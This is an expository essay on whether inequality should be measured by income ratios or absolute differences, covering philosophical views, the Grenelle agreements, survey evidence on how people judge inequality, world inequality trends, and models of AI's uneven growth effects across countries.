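Pluralists have to weigh the two values against each other, and Parfit thinks there is no principle for doing this. If half the people are at 200 and half at some lower level N, he finds it hard to say whether that is better than everyone being at 150 when N is between about 120 and 150. The Gini welfare function, which equals mean income minus the absolute Gini, ranks the two outcomes equally when N is about 133. Another function would give a different value. But the same function yields both the Gini and the absolute Gini, so how much weight a pluralist gives to equality is a separate choice from whether to count ratios or differences.

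The growth argument is stronger against using an absolute measure to judge a government's performance each year. Such a measure rises in nearly every good year for the economy, so a rise is weak evidence of how well the government did. The measure is more informative for comparing two ways of sharing the same growth.

### Subramanian's two millionaires

An absolute measure gives the same score to a pair of people with 1 million and 2 million as to a pair with nothing and 1 million. Subramanian finds this morally odd, since both people in the first pair are millionaires, while one in the second is destitute. If the inequality in the second pair is more serious, translation invariance fails, because adding the same amount to everyone's holdings can change how serious the inequality is.

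Subramanian's example, however, changes the ratio and also makes one person destitute. Poverty plays no part in a comparison of 1 and 2 million with 11 and 12 million. The ratio falls sharply, from 2 to 1.09, but many people would not care much about either gap. If so, much of the example's force comes from the destitution.

A defender of absolute measures can also say that the two gaps are equally large but not equally bad. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz draws this distinction in *The size of inequality and its badness*, where the badness of a gap may depend on the welfare levels at either end. But most people want an inequality index to track badness, and this defence concedes that absolute measures don't always do so.

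The example also doesn't specifically support ratios, because it suggests that a given sum of money matters less between richer people, but not how quickly its importance declines. Allègre, an economist at the French research institute OFCE, thinks it declines faster than ratios imply. In France, a person with €500 a month lives in dire poverty and one with €1,000 is at the poverty line. A person with €5,000 and one with €10,000 live in much the same way, though the richer one has a somewhat larger home and eats in better restaurants. The ratio is 2 in both cases and the gap is ten times larger in the second, but Allègre believes that inequality may be lower there.

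How money turns into well-being decides between these three verdicts:

- If well-being rises in proportion to income, the second pair's gap in well-being is ten times the first pair's, as an absolute measure implies.
- If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so that each doubling adds the same amount, the two gaps are equal, as a relative measure implies.
- If each doubling of income adds half as much well-being as the one before, the second gap is only a tenth of the first, as Allègre's view requires.

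Allègre's evidence is that people pay more than 10 percent of a high income to insure against losing 10 percent of a low one. If that is right, even relative measures overstate inequality in rich societies. One remedy is to subtract the cost of subsistence from each income before calculating the Gini. With subsistence at 10 thousand, the Gini of the five households is 0.464 at the starting point, 0.422 after the doubling and 0.617 after the slump. Ebert called this concept of inequality ultra-rightist and expected few people to adopt it, but here it has a fairly ordinary justification.

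The weakness of this method is that someone has to choose the subsistence level. Milanovic and colleagues used $400 a year, which was one fortieth of average income in Sweden and one fifty-eighth in the United States, so subtracting it hardly affected the comparison between the two countries. Allègre doubts that anyone could live on that amount in Sweden, and a more realistic figure could change the results even for rich countries.

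### The Grenelle agreements and Kolm's labels

The best-known case for counting differences comes from France. After the general strike of May 1968, the government, unions and employers negotiated the Grenelle agreements. By Kolm's account, which Ostasiewicz retells, these raised all pay by 13 percent, and many low-paid workers felt cheated because they thought inequality had grown. A 13 percent raise gives 130 francs to a worker earning 1,000 francs and 650 francs to one earning 5,000. The argument is that an inequality measure should match what people who live with inequality mean by the word, which for these workers was the absolute gap in pay.

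The history is more complicated than Kolm's account. One speaker at a conference held by the French labour ministry's history committee recalls that the minimum wage rose by 35 percent and low wages by 25 percent (CHATEFP, *Des « accords » de Grenelle à la section syndicale d'entreprise*, 2008). The parties never signed the Grenelle text. If higher wages rose by 13 percent, the gap condition implies that the difference in francs narrowed between a minimum-wage worker and anyone earning up to 2.7 times as much, and widened for anyone earning more than that. Kolm's workers could still have been right about their own branch of industry, or about the gap between themselves and their managers.

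French workers also complained about ratios. At the same conference, the political scientist Jean-Marie Pernot described the 35 percent rise as merely catching up, because the government had linked the minimum wage to prices during the 1960s while average wages grew faster. The miners' strike of 1963 began over pay that had fallen 11 percent behind private-sector wages. The remedy was also relative, since the new minimum wage followed average wages as well as prices.

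Even if every low-paid worker in France had thought in terms of differences, that would not prove that differences are what matters morally. Researchers have since surveyed people on the question, and the answers vary.

Kolm called absolute measures "leftist", a label that fits cases like Grenelle, where incomes are growing, but fits badly when incomes fall. Suppose the five households must give up a total of 50 thousand. If each loses 10 thousand, the absolute Gini stays at 23.2, although the poorest household loses half its income and the richest loses 7 percent. If each loses a sixth of its income, the ordinary Gini stays at 0.387, and the richest household loses 25 thousand while the poorest loses 3.3 thousand. Most trade unions would choose the second plan, which leaves only the "rightist" measure, the ordinary Gini, unchanged. Subramanian therefore applies the labels only to periods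 of income growth.

### Equal claims on new income

Another argument for counting differences concerns the new income that growth creates. If nobody has a special claim to that income, everyone has an equal claim to it, so dividing it equally favours nobody. Giving each person the same sum should then leave inequality unchanged, a property called translation invariance.

Subramanian gives the example of two people whose incomes grow from 1 to 2 and from 100 to 105. The poorer person's income doubles while the richer person's rises by only 5 percent, so any relative index shows a large fall in inequality. But the richer person receives 5 of the 6 new units of income.

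Parfit's lecture mentions an objection from the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick. People produce new income and may be entitled to it, so one can't judge a distribution without knowing its history. Parfit sets this aside by considering only cases in which nobody deserves more than anyone else. Some income comes close to this, such as publicly owned goods that officials distribute. Equal shares are a natural default there, since any other division could look like favouritism. The case for equal claims is therefore stronger for windfalls than for wages.

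A harder question is why households should have equal claims only to new income. If they have equal claims to the whole 600 thousand after the doubling, each should have 120 thousand, whatever it had before. Limiting the claims to the extra 300 thousand means accepting the old gaps as settled, even though this year's new income is part of next year's old income. The best answer is that the argument concerns what would make inequality larger or smaller, not what would be fair overall. A person can think the starting point unjust and still want to know whether growth has made inequality worse.

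### Complaints

The philosopher Larry Temkin treats inequality as a kind of unfairness. In *Inequality* (2001), he describes a child who gets one piece of candy, sees another child get two and immediately calls it unfair. On this view, it is bad for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own, and those people have a complaint. *Complaints and inequality*, by Frank Cowell and Udo Ebert, quotes Temkin's point that the best-off may dislike inequality as much as anyone but have nothing to complain about.

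It seems natural to measure a person's complaint about inequality by how much less they have than others. That amount is a difference, so inequality should be measured by adding up differences. The absolute Gini fits because it is built from each household's shortfall from every richer one.

But Temkin's complaints are about how well off people are, and income is only a means to that. Parfit similarly says that each unit in his examples is an equal benefit to anyone who receives it, so the units can't be equal sums of money, because money usually benefits poorer people more. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, the difference in well-being between two people depends only on the ratio of their incomes. A philosopher who cares about differences in well-being can then agree with an economist who measures inequality by ratios of income.

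Someone who prefers money gaps can answer that well-being is hard to observe, while a money gap corresponds to actual goods. At the starting point, the richest household can buy 130 thousand more in goods each year than the poorest. After the doubling, it can buy 260 thousand more. Whether the poorest household's complaint has also doubled depends on how much the additional goods matter, which is part of the dispute over how money affects well-being.

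Critics often call complaints about gaps a form of envy. Temkin replies that an egalitarian can condemn the inequality between the leader and followers of an ancient clan while being much better off than any of them, so envy can't explain the complaint.

Temkin does not object to inequality that people deserve or choose, such as the inequality between parents who make sacrifices and the children who benefit. But an index calculated from incomes alone, whether relative or absolute, can't distinguish such cases from other inequality.

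### Why an absolute measure can fall in a slump

In the slump, total income falls by 75 thousand, and each kind of measure has its own idea of a neutral way to share the loss:

| Household | Before | Equal loss of 15 each | Equal loss of 25% | Slump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 20 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Second | 30 | 15 | 22.5 | 15 |
| Third | 40 | 25 | 30 | 25 |
| Fourth | 60 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Richest | 150 | 135 | 112.5 | 130 |

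The absolute Gini would not change if every household lost 15 thousand, though the poorest would be left with only 5 thousand. The slump leaves the poorest household with 5 thousand more than that equal loss would and the richest with 5 thousand less, so the absolute Gini falls from 23.2 to 21.6. The ordinary Gini would not change if every household lost 25 percent. In the slump, the three poorest households lose more than 25 percent and the richest loses less, so the ordinary Gini rises.

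No single index can measure inequality by differences when incomes grow and by ratios when they shrink, though this would match many people's intuitions about both Grenelle and the slump. An index depends only on the incomes, not on whether they have just risen or fallen. If adding 10 to incomes of 20 and 150 leaves inequality the same, then taking 10 away from 30 and 160 must also leave it the same. Subramanian notes that this equal treatment of gains and losses is a well-known problem with absolute measures.

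### Levelling down

The slump is also a case of what Parfit calls levelling down, in which people become more equal because some become worse off and nobody becomes better off. Telic egalitarianism, his term for the view that inequality is bad in itself, implies that such a change is better in one respect. Parfit regards this as a serious objection to the view.

Hausman replies that egalitarians need not think levelling down is good overall. Parfit (2012) finds this reply insufficient because a moral theory should also be right about which facts make an outcome better. Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the levelling down objection. One way is to deny that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Temkin's *Egalitarianism Defended* (2003) challenges a version of that principle.

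The choice of measure affects how often telic egalitarians face the problem. Those who count differences must say that destroying half of everyone's income is an improvement in one respect, because it halves every gap, while those who count ratios need not, because the ratios stay the same. But relative measures don't avoid the problem altogether. If the five incomes fell to 19, 28, 36, 50 and 100, everyone would be worse off, yet the Gini would fall from 0.387 to 0.316.

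Parfit also describes deontic egalitarians, who think inequality is unjust when it results from wrongdoing, but not bad in itself. They see no injustice in the inequality caused by a slump that nobody could have prevented. They would use a measure of inequality to judge decisions, such as how a government shares out the losses, and could use different measures for different decisions.

Other people object to inequality only because of its effects. Parfit tests for this view by imagining that people in one half of the world are at 100, people in the other half are at 200, and neither half knows about the other. Someone who sees nothing wrong with this, but objects to the same inequality within one country, probably cares about its effects. On this view, the right measure is whichever best predicts those effects, which is a question for research.

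### Priority and having enough

Parfit's alternative to equality is the Priority View, which holds that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are, judged by the recipients' own level and not by their distance from anyone else. T. M. Scanlon, in *The diversity of objections to inequality*, describes a similar reason for redistribution. Its strength is a function of how urgent the claims of the worse-off are, "not of the magnitude of the gap". The gap matters only because richer people can help without becoming as badly off themselves.

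A prioritarian doesn't need an inequality index. Welfare functions that add up a score for each household, such as those behind the Atkinson and Kolm indices, suit prioritarianism because each score depends only on that household's income. The Gini welfare function doesn't, because it weights households by income rank. For a prioritarian, choosing between ratios and differences means deciding how quickly priority declines as people become richer.

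Temkin warns against confusing priority for the poor with equality. John Rawls's maximin principle favours whatever most improves the position of the worst-off group. It allows any increase in inequality that benefits that group even slightly, though it has a reputation as an egalitarian idea. Under maximin, the owners' boom is better than the starting point, because the poorest household's income rises from 20 to 30 thousand.

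Harry Frankfurt's 1987 essay *Equality as a Moral Ideal* rejects comparison more completely, arguing that what matters morally is whether everyone has enough, and that if everyone did, it would not matter that some had more. Roger Crisp defends a related view with an example set in Beverly Hills, in which someone can give fine wine to a few rich people or to many who are even richer. Crisp doubts that being slightly less rich gives anyone a stronger claim to the wine. Temkin (2003) notes that the example challenges egalitarians as well as prioritarians, and replies to it.

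The table applies these views to the doubling and the slump. It assumes that "enough" is 25 thousand a year.

| What is counted | Starting point | Doubling | Slump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | 0.387 | 0.387 | 0.48 |
| Absolute Gini (thousands) | 23.2 | 46.4 | 21.6 |
| Total shortfall from the richest household, in money (thousands) | 450 | 900 | 425 |
| Total shortfall from the richest household, in logarithms of income | 5.86 | 5.86 | 7.43 |
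| Equal equivalent, priority declining with ratios (thousands) | 46.4 | 92.8 | 29.4 |
| Equal equivalent, priority declining with differences (thousands) | 37.2 | 63.8 | 24.5 |
| Total shortfall from having enough (thousands) | 5 | 0 | 25 |

The first four rows measure inequality or complaints, and the verdict depends on whether one counts ratios or differences. In the last three rows, the doubling is better than the starting point and the slump is worse either way. People who care about priority or sufficiency can therefore mostly ignore the dispute over measures when judging growth and recession.

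Prioritarians and sufficientarians can't entirely ignore the choice between ratios and differences. Prioritarians can disagree about how much a gain for the rich is worth when the poor lose a little, depending on how quickly they think priority declines as people become better off. Sufficientarians have to decide where to set the threshold for "enough". Allègre's French example puts the poverty line at about €1,000 a month, far above what bare survival requires. If the threshold rises with average income, as official poverty lines in Europe do, a person's shortfall depends on what others earn, and doubling every income would double the shortfall.

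## What people judge unequal when asked

Kolm's story about Grenelle rests on how one country's workers reacted in one year. Economists have since surveyed thousands of people to see whether they judge inequality by ratios or by differences, usually by asking them to compare two short lists of incomes. Most of these surveys are modeled on a questionnaire that Amiel and Cowell gave to 1,108 students in the United States, Britain, Israel and Germany, reported in *Measurement of income inequality* (1992). One question compared incomes of (5, 8, 10) with (10, 16, 20), and another compared (5, 8, 10) with (10, 13, 15). Students marked the list they thought more unequal, or said that the two were the same.

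In the student answers that Jancewicz reprints in *Measurement of Income Inequality Re-examined*, 37 percent were consistent with judging by ratios, saying that doubling every income leaves inequality unchanged and that adding 5 to every income lowers it. Another 17 percent were consistent with judging by differences, saying that doubling raises inequality and that adding 5 leaves it unchanged. An intermediate view, that doubling raises inequality and equal additions lower it, accounted for 15 percent. Nine percent said that neither change affected inequality, a result no useful index can give, and 8 percent said that both changes lowered it.

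Other researchers repeated the exercise with different groups. Harrison and Seidl (1994), in *Perceptional Inequality and Preferential Judgments*, surveyed more than 1,700 students at five German universities. Ballano and Ruiz-Castillo, in *Searching by questionaire for the meaning of income inequality*, included economics professors and trade union staff as well as Spanish students. Jancewicz gave the original questionnaire to 131 Polish students and then interviewed some whose answers looked contradictory. Barletta, Ferreira and Salvucci (2023), in *Absolute or relative*, asked 1,193 people aged 15 to 33 in two Mozambican cities which of two villages was more equal.

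| Survey | Respondents | Support for scale invariance | Support for translation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amiel and Cowell | students, four countries | 37% | 17% |
| Ballano and Ruiz-Castillo | mixed, Spain | 30% | 19% |
| Harrison and Seidl | students, Germany | 39% | 31% |
| Jancewicz | students, Poland | 16% | 26% |
| Barletta and colleagues | young city dwellers, Mozambique | 11% | 4% |

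Neither rule had majority support in any of these groups. Ueda and Hasegawa's *Perception of Income Distribution* (2002) also found less support for scale invariance among Japanese students than Amiel and Cowell had found. The student samples were not random, so the differences between countries mean little.

### How many people count differences

In Ravallion's surveys, far more people seem to judge inequality by absolute differences. Ravallion (2018), in *What might explain today's conflicting narratives on global inequality?*, asked 460 students at Georgetown University whether (1, 2, 3) or (2, 4, 6) was more unequal, and 56 percent chose (2, 4, 6). Of 247 people on Twitter, 48 percent chose (2, 4, 6) and 45 percent saw no difference in inequality. The students answer before their course reaches inequality measurement, according to Economics and Poverty's *Student views on inequality*,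 so the lectures can't have taught them what to answer.

Ravallion concludes from the earlier experiments that 40 to 60 percent of participants think in absolute terms. The figure in Amiel and Cowell's data is 17 percent, but the two figures are based on different ways of counting. Amiel and Cowell also asked in words about doubling all incomes, and 40 percent of their students said it would increase inequality. Of those 40 percentage points, 21 came from students who said that equal additions would lower inequality, which is the intermediate view, and 17 came from students who said that equal additions would change nothing, which is the absolute view. A question about doubling alone can't tell the two groups apart.

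Intermediate views may have been rarer among the Georgetown students. *Is Global Inequality Really Falling?* (Ravallion 2018) presents a fuller table of their answers. In it, 51 percent said that (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 4) were equally unequal, which is the answer an absolute measure gives, and 44 percent thought the first more unequal. The table reports each question separately, so it doesn't show how many students gave the absolute answer to both.

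The Mozambican survey shows how misleading a single question can be. When one village had double the incomes of the other, 39 percent gave the absolute answer and 19 percent the relative one. When one village had 2,000 meticais more per household, 11 percent gave the absolute answer and 70 percent the relative one. People with intermediate views count as absolutists on the doubling question and as relativists on the other, so the more common answer changes even though no one's views do.

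Barletta and colleagues also tested a case like the catching-up future. The two households had 1,000 and 10,000 meticais in one village, and 5,000 and 30,000 in the other. The first village had a higher ratio (10 versus 6) but a smaller gap (9,000 versus 25,000 meticais). The second village seemed more equal to 52 percent of respondents, and the first to 42 percent.

Some of that 42 percent may have been guessing. Another question compared the first village with one where households had 5,000 and 12,000. That village is more equal by both the ratio and the gap, but 16 percent still called it less equal. Overall, 28 percent answered both questions as someone who judges inequality by the gap would.

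### Income levels, losses and wording

*Risk and Inequality Perceptions* (Amiel and Cowell, 2001) tested whether people's judgments of inequality depend on how rich the society is. It asked 236 students about an imaginary country, Alfaland, where average income is 1,000 and basic needs cost 400. Each region has a poorer half and a richer half. The table gives the answers for regions whose incomes differ by the same percentage.

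| Incomes compared | Second region less unequal | Same | Second region more unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (200, 400) and (400, 800) | 40% | 28% | 29% |
| (600, 900) and (900, 1,350) | 24% | 22% | 53% |
| (1,200, 1,800) and (1,800, 2,700) | 16% | 24% | 59% |

Scale invariance requires the answer "same" in every row, but at most 28 percent of students gave that answer in any row. Because the same students answered all nine numerical questions, the rise from 29 to 59 percent in the last column means that at least 30 percent changed their answer as incomes rose. Many seemed to know they were doing this. When asked in words what kind of change leaves inequality unaltered, 32 percent chose proportional additions, 11 percent chose equal additions, and 41 percent said it depended on income levels. Amiel and Cowell (1997) had already reached the same conclusion in *Income transformation and income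 inequality*.

The first row doubles incomes while the other two raise them by half, so the rows are not perfectly comparable, but the poverty line probably explains much of the pattern. In the first row, the poorer half's income rises from half the cost of basic needs to the full cost. Ravallion's lists came without a poverty line, and the level of income made almost no difference to the answers. 56 percent thought (2, 4, 6) more unequal than (1, 2, 3), and 57 percent thought (4, 8, 12) more unequal than (2, 4, 6).

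The students' answers don't fit the usual intermediate measures either. As a society gets richer, a Bossert–Pfingsten index behaves more and more like a relative measure, whereas these students moved toward judging inequality by absolute differences.

People also treat losses differently from gains. In Amiel and Cowell's original survey, 35 percent said that adding a fixed sum to every income leaves inequality the same, but only 28 percent said this about deducting a fixed sum, and 64 percent said that a deduction increases inequality. One Polish student told Jancewicz that logically the answer should be "the same", but that people who had to "count every penny" would feel the inequality more. As in the slump, no single index can match this intuition.

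Jancewicz's interviews turned up several more mundane problems:

- Some students marked "the same" when they meant "I don't know". When Jancewicz asked people who had answered "the same" twice to rank all three lists together, most put them at different levels and so chose between the two rules.
- The original questionnaire attached a reason to each possible answer about doubling. One student dropped an intended answer because the reason printed beside it seemed improper.
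- The lists had no currency, so some students pictured 1 as 100 or 1,000 zlotys. Some of these same students said that multiplying every income changes inequality.

Across all five questions about doubling, adding and deducting, only eight of the Polish students consistently supported scale invariance and ten translation invariance.

### The same distribution in different statistics

Most people learn about inequality from published statistics, and the choice of statistic also affects their judgment. In *The Metric is the Message?*, Siniakova, Sund and van der Weele (2026) showed 1,246 Americans charts of the income distribution in six countries, two of them invented. One group saw only the charts. The other groups also saw the Gini coefficient, the top 10 percent's share, the bottom 40 percent's share, or the Palma ratio, which is the top 10 percent's share divided by the bottom 40 percent's.

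People who saw the Gini rated the same distributions 0.45 points more equal on a ten-point scale, and 0.36 points fairer, than people who saw only the charts. Seeing the top 10 percent's share had the opposite effect, making the distributions seem 0.26 points more unequal and 0.30 points less fair. Participants also chose a tax rate for a group of workers paid in line with each distribution, and the researchers carried out one randomly chosen decision with real money. Seeing the top share instead of the Gini raised the chosen rate by about 3.5 percentage points. The researchers estimate that the Gini of the underlying distribution would have to rise by 0.12 to 0.17 to have the same effect, which is more than the global Gini fell between 1975 and 2010 (about 0.11).

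The tax result is less certain than the others. Siniakova and colleagues pooled the three share statistics, compared them with the Gini and the bare charts, and found a 3.2-point difference in tax rates, with a standard error of 1.4. Among 255 academics and policy experts, those who saw the Gini also perceived less inequality than those who saw the top share, but the two groups did not differ in their fairness ratings or tax choices.

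All four statistics in this experiment are relative, so it can't show how people would react to an absolute one. *Communication matters* (Oppel 2023) comes closer to testing this. Four groups of about 510 people rated the fairness of three imaginary distributions of wealth, with Gini coefficients of 0.328, 0.468 and 0.603. Two groups saw what the poorest, median and richest person held in units of wealth, one saw percentages, and one saw multiples of the poorest person's holding. Among people who saw units, fairness ratings fell more steeply as inequality rose.

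That fits the idea that people react more strongly to money gaps than to ratios, but Oppel's versions were not equivalent. In the least unequal distribution, the richest person held about twice as much as the median person in every version. The richest held nearly 8 times as much as the poorest in the large-unit version, but 189 times as much in the percentage version and 3,900 times as much in the version with multiples. These different ratios may explain some of the difference between the groups.

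### Can popular judgment be wrong?

In *Thinking about Inequality*, Amiel and Cowell (1999) ask whether the economist's concept of inequality is "a thing apart, perpetuated through serial brainwashing" in the way economists study and teach it. If it is, an index that repeatedly conflicts with what people call unequal may measure something real, but it does not measure inequality. Jancewicz argues that policymakers care about inequality mainly because citizens do, so a statistic that guides policy should match what citizens mean by the word. Ravallion claims only that people who judge inequality by absolute differences "are not wrong" and have another concept in mind.

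Others reply that many survey responses are too muddled to be grounds for correcting anybody. For example, 24 percent of the Polish students accepted both invariances on the number questions, although the two conflict. Opinions about inequality are unstable in other surveys too. *Attitudes Toward Economic Inequality* (2018) uses data from 40 countries and an American experiment to show that perceptual biases explain much of the apparent worldwide agreement on how much more top earners should make.

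People may also confuse poverty with inequality. In Amiel and Cowell's original survey, 12 percent chose the answer that doubling all incomes lowers inequality because more people can then meet their basic needs. In Mozambique, 34 percent said that both doubling incomes and adding a fixed sum made a village more equal, which was the most common pair of answers. Barletta and colleagues think these people may have seen any rise in income as equalising, though the questionnaire couldn't test this. Harrison and Seidl distinguish between perceiving how spread out incomes are and judging how good the whole distribution is, and some respondents may have done the second when asked to do the first.

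But confusing poverty with inequality makes growth seem to reduce inequality, so it can't explain why so many people say that proportional growth raises it. In Alfaland, that answer became more common once everyone could afford basic needs. If poverty were the main source of confusion, clearing it up would lead more people to reject scale invariance in favour of intermediate or absolute views.

Letting surveys overrule an axiom also has a drawback, because it would rule out more than relative indices. Aymeric and Magdalou (2024) asked a representative sample of 1,028 French people to compare distributions before and after a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one. Respondents judged that the transfer reduced inequality in only 38 percent of the numerical answers. Many people apparently object when a transfer passes over the very poorest, or when the very richest contribute nothing.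 Following survey opinion would therefore mean rejecting the transfer principle too, and with it nearly every relative and absolute index in use.

Aymeric and Magdalou then estimated how much weight each person gave to incomes at different ranks. Few individuals matched the Gini's weights, but the median person matched them almost exactly. This gives the Gini some support, but it doesn't help settle whether inequality should be measured by ratios or differences between incomes. The distributions in each pair had the same mean, so the Gini and the absolute Gini rank them identically.

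Surveys are therefore better evidence of what people mean by "inequality" than of which kind of inequality matters. They show fairly clearly that ratios are not the default measure outside economics, but it is quite unclear how many people use differences instead.

### Reporting forecasts in Gini points

Suppose a forecaster says that AI will double every household's income and leave inequality unchanged, because the Gini stays at 0.387. If the public resembles Ravallion's students, about half will think the forecaster is wrong. In the catching-up future, the forecaster would say that inequality will fall by 6 Gini points, but the Mozambican survey suggests that a large minority would call the same change a rise. Adding the top 10 percent's share wouldn't help, since it is also a relative measure.

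Gini points are also hard to interpret. In the American experiment, all but five of the 1,246 participants answered correctly when asked whether a higher value of a statistic meant more inequality. Yet almost a third of those who saw a statistic wrongly predicted which way it would move after a 50 percent tax with the revenue shared equally. A reader who can't tell which way a large redistribution moves an index is unlikely to know what a change of two points means for anyone's income.

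A forecaster can avoid most of these problems by publishing incomes as well as the index. For the catching-up future, it would be enough to say that the poorest household goes from 20 to 50 thousand and the richest from 150 to 270 thousand. Readers can then judge by either the ratio, which falls from 7.5 to 5.4, or the gap, which grows from 130 to 220 thousand. Publishing mean income next to the Gini also lets anyone calculate the absolute Gini.

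If Oppel is right that money amounts make people more sensitive to inequality, they are no more neutral than Gini points, which is a reason to report both. The poverty rate should appear separately, because many people will otherwise try to infer it from the inequality index.

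## Gaps between rich and poor countries

Ravallion names two value judgements, as well as the choice between ratios and differences, that divided the sides in the dispute over globalization. They disagreed about whether to give equal weight to each person or to each country, and about how much weight to give new inequalities among people who had started out equal.

China and India have more than a third of the world's people but are only two countries, so their fast growth lowers world inequality if every person counts equally but barely affects it if every country does. Brookings' *That Silly Inequality Debate* attributes the 1990s fall in the number of people living on less than $1 a day to these two countries. But it treats the debate over trends as a distraction from "the terrible gap in average incomes" between rich and poor countries.

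### World inequality from 1975 to 2010

Niño-Zarazúa, Roope and Tarp, in *Global Inequality*, applied relative, intermediate and absolute measures to the same data. Their data on how income is divided among households covered 55 countries with 77 percent of the world's population around 1975, and 107 countries with 83 percent around 2010. For each country they generated 1,000 synthetic people whose incomes matched the recorded shares and whose average income matched GDP per person, in 2005 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. They then combined these people into one world distribution, weighting each country by its population.

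| Measure | Kind | 1975 | 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | relative | 0.739 | 0.631 | −15% |
| Coefficient of variation | relative | 1.899 | 1.650 | −13% |
| Gini × absolute Gini | intermediate | 2,931 | 4,232 | +44% |
| Krtscha's index | intermediate | 19,342 | 28,902 | +49% |
| Absolute Gini | absolute | 3,964 | 6,703 | +69% |
| Standard deviation | absolute | 10,184 | 17,518 | +72% |

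These figures imply that mean income nearly doubled, from about $5,360 to $10,620. For the absolute Gini to stay level, the world's ordinary Gini would have had to fall to 0.373, below the 0.412 that Niño-Zarazúa and colleagues calculated for North America (the United States and Canada) in 2010.

More equality within each country would not have been enough to keep the absolute Gini from rising between 1975 and 2010. If every country had shared its 2010 income as Sweden did, the absolute Gini would have been 6,043. If everyone had received their country's average income, it would still have been 5,569, which is 40 percent above its 1975 level. But with Swedish income shares everywhere, Krtscha's index would have been 18,191, slightly below its 1975 level.

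The fall in global relative inequality came entirely from countries' average incomes drawing closer together. Niño-Zarazúa and colleagues show this with the mean log deviation, a relative index that, like the Theil index, can be split into inequality between countries and inequality within them. The between-country part fell from 1.087 to 0.507, while the within-country part rose from 0.262 to 0.297. Anything that stopped poor countries from catching up would therefore end the only thing that has been reducing global relative inequality.

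The data have weaknesses, but the fall in relative inequality seems solid. Niño-Zarazúa and colleagues recalculated the Gini on the extreme assumption that China and India were as equal as Hungary in 1975 and as unequal as South Africa in 2010, and it still fell from 0.735 to 0.691. A bigger problem is that surveys miss top incomes, since rich people often refuse to answer. Ravallion reports that when Sudhir Anand and Paul Segal added data on top incomes, they found a decline in relative inequality only from 2005. Absolute inequality rose for longer, continuing to 2019 in UNU-WIDER's series.

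### When world inequality is rising

A person who accepts only relative measures can also conclude that world inequality has been rising. Ravallion lists four conditions, any one of which is enough to reverse the usual claim that it has fallen since about 1990:

- **A high weight on the poorest.** The Atkinson index for the world fell between 1988 and 2008 when its parameter ε was 4 or less and rose when it was 5. At 5, a dollar counts 32 times as much for someone with half the income.
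- **A strong dislike of very high incomes.** The richest 1 percent of people raised their share of world income from 12 to 15 percent over the same twenty years.
- **A national point of view.** If people care only about their standing within their own country, then world inequality is the average inequality inside countries, which has edged upward.
- **Counting differences.** The Gini fell slightly, from 0.72 to 0.71, while the absolute Gini rose by a quarter. The poorest 5 percent gained 7 cents a day and the richest 1 percent almost $70.

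Some of these conditions are more plausible than others. Economists rarely set ε above 2, so the first requires unusually strong concern for the very poorest. Evidence on life satisfaction points against the third. Ravallion uses a study in which people with the same income report being more satisfied in richer countries, perhaps because public services are better. Adjusting for this makes world inequality much higher in every year, but it still falls over time. Disliking very high incomes and judging inequality by absolute differences are both ordinary views, and many people in the surveys on inequality hold the second.

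Ravallion compared surveys taken years apart in developing countries and found that the growth rate of average income had a correlation of 0.18 with changes in the relative Gini and 0.90 with changes in the absolute Gini. Poverty also tended to fall faster where the absolute Gini rose faster. A government that tried to stop the absolute Gini from rising would therefore probably end up with more poor people.

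### How long the money gap widens

If two countries grow at constant, continuously compounded rates, the gap condition gives a simple way to calculate when the absolute income gap between them stops widening. The date when their incomes become equal depends only on the starting ratio of their incomes and the difference between their growth rates.

Suppose income per person starts at $50,000 in a rich country and $5,000 in a poor one, and grows by 2 percent a year in the rich country and 6 percent in the poor one. The absolute gap widens for ln(10/3)/0.04, or about 30 years, while the ratio of their incomes falls from 10 to 3. The gap then narrows, and incomes are equal after ln(10)/0.04, or about 58 years from the start. The table adds a case in which AI raises both growth rates by two percentage points, and one in which it raises only the rich country's.

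| | No AI boost (6% and 2%) | Boost to both (8% and 4%) | Boost to the rich country only (6% and 4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap stops widening after | 30 years | 40 years | 95 years |
| Ratio of incomes then | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Gap at its peak | $60,900 | $125,000 | $741,000 |
| Parity after | 58 years | 58 years | 115 years |

When AI raises both growth rates equally, the ratio between the two countries is the same in every year as it would have been without AI, so a relative measure of inequality shows no effect. An absolute measure shows the gap widening for ten years longer and peaking at twice the size. But the poor country is much better off, with about $55,000 a person after 30 years instead of $30,000.

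If growth speeds up only in the rich country, the poor country still grows faster, so the ratio between their incomes falls. But the absolute gap widens for most of a century, and the two countries are unlikely to reach parity within the lifetime of anyone now alive.

Ravallion did a similar calculation for two groups in the 2008 world income distribution, people just above the middle and people around the 85th percentile, who are roughly the lower middle class of rich countries. The richer group had 5.7 times the income of the poorer one. If both kept their growth rates of the previous twenty years, 3.6 percent a year for the poorer group and 0.23 percent for the richer, their incomes would converge in 53 years. If the richer group's growth rose to 1 percent, the absolute gap would widen for 20 years and close after about 70. Ravallion adds that such figures need "a grain of salt", since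 hardly any country has grown by 6 percent a year for half a century, and growth usually slows as a country approaches the richest ones.

### What a model of AI across countries predicts

Equal boosts are a convenient assumption, and economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expect unequal ones. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, simulated the world economy in eight regions over ten years. In their model, a region's productivity gain depends on three things:

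- exposure, the share of workers in occupations that overlap heavily with what AI can do;
- preparedness, an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation;
- access to chips, data and AI systems, which is complete in the main scenarios.

The model multiplies the three factors together and scales a benchmark productivity gain, based on earlier simulations for the United Kingdom, in proportion to the product. In sectors that trade little with other countries, such as health care and education, American exposure is 0.67 and preparedness is 0.77, compared with 0.47 and 0.35 in low-income countries. The product is 0.516 for the United States and 0.165 for low-income countries, so their productivity gain in these sectors is 32 percent of the American one. The model then calculates the effects on investment, trade and output.

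In the optimistic scenario, world output after ten years is nearly 4 percent higher than it would have been without AI. The gain is 5.4 percent in the United States, 4.4 percent in the European Union and Switzerland, 3.5 percent in China and 2.7 percent in low-income countries. In the pessimistic scenario every gain is about a third as large.

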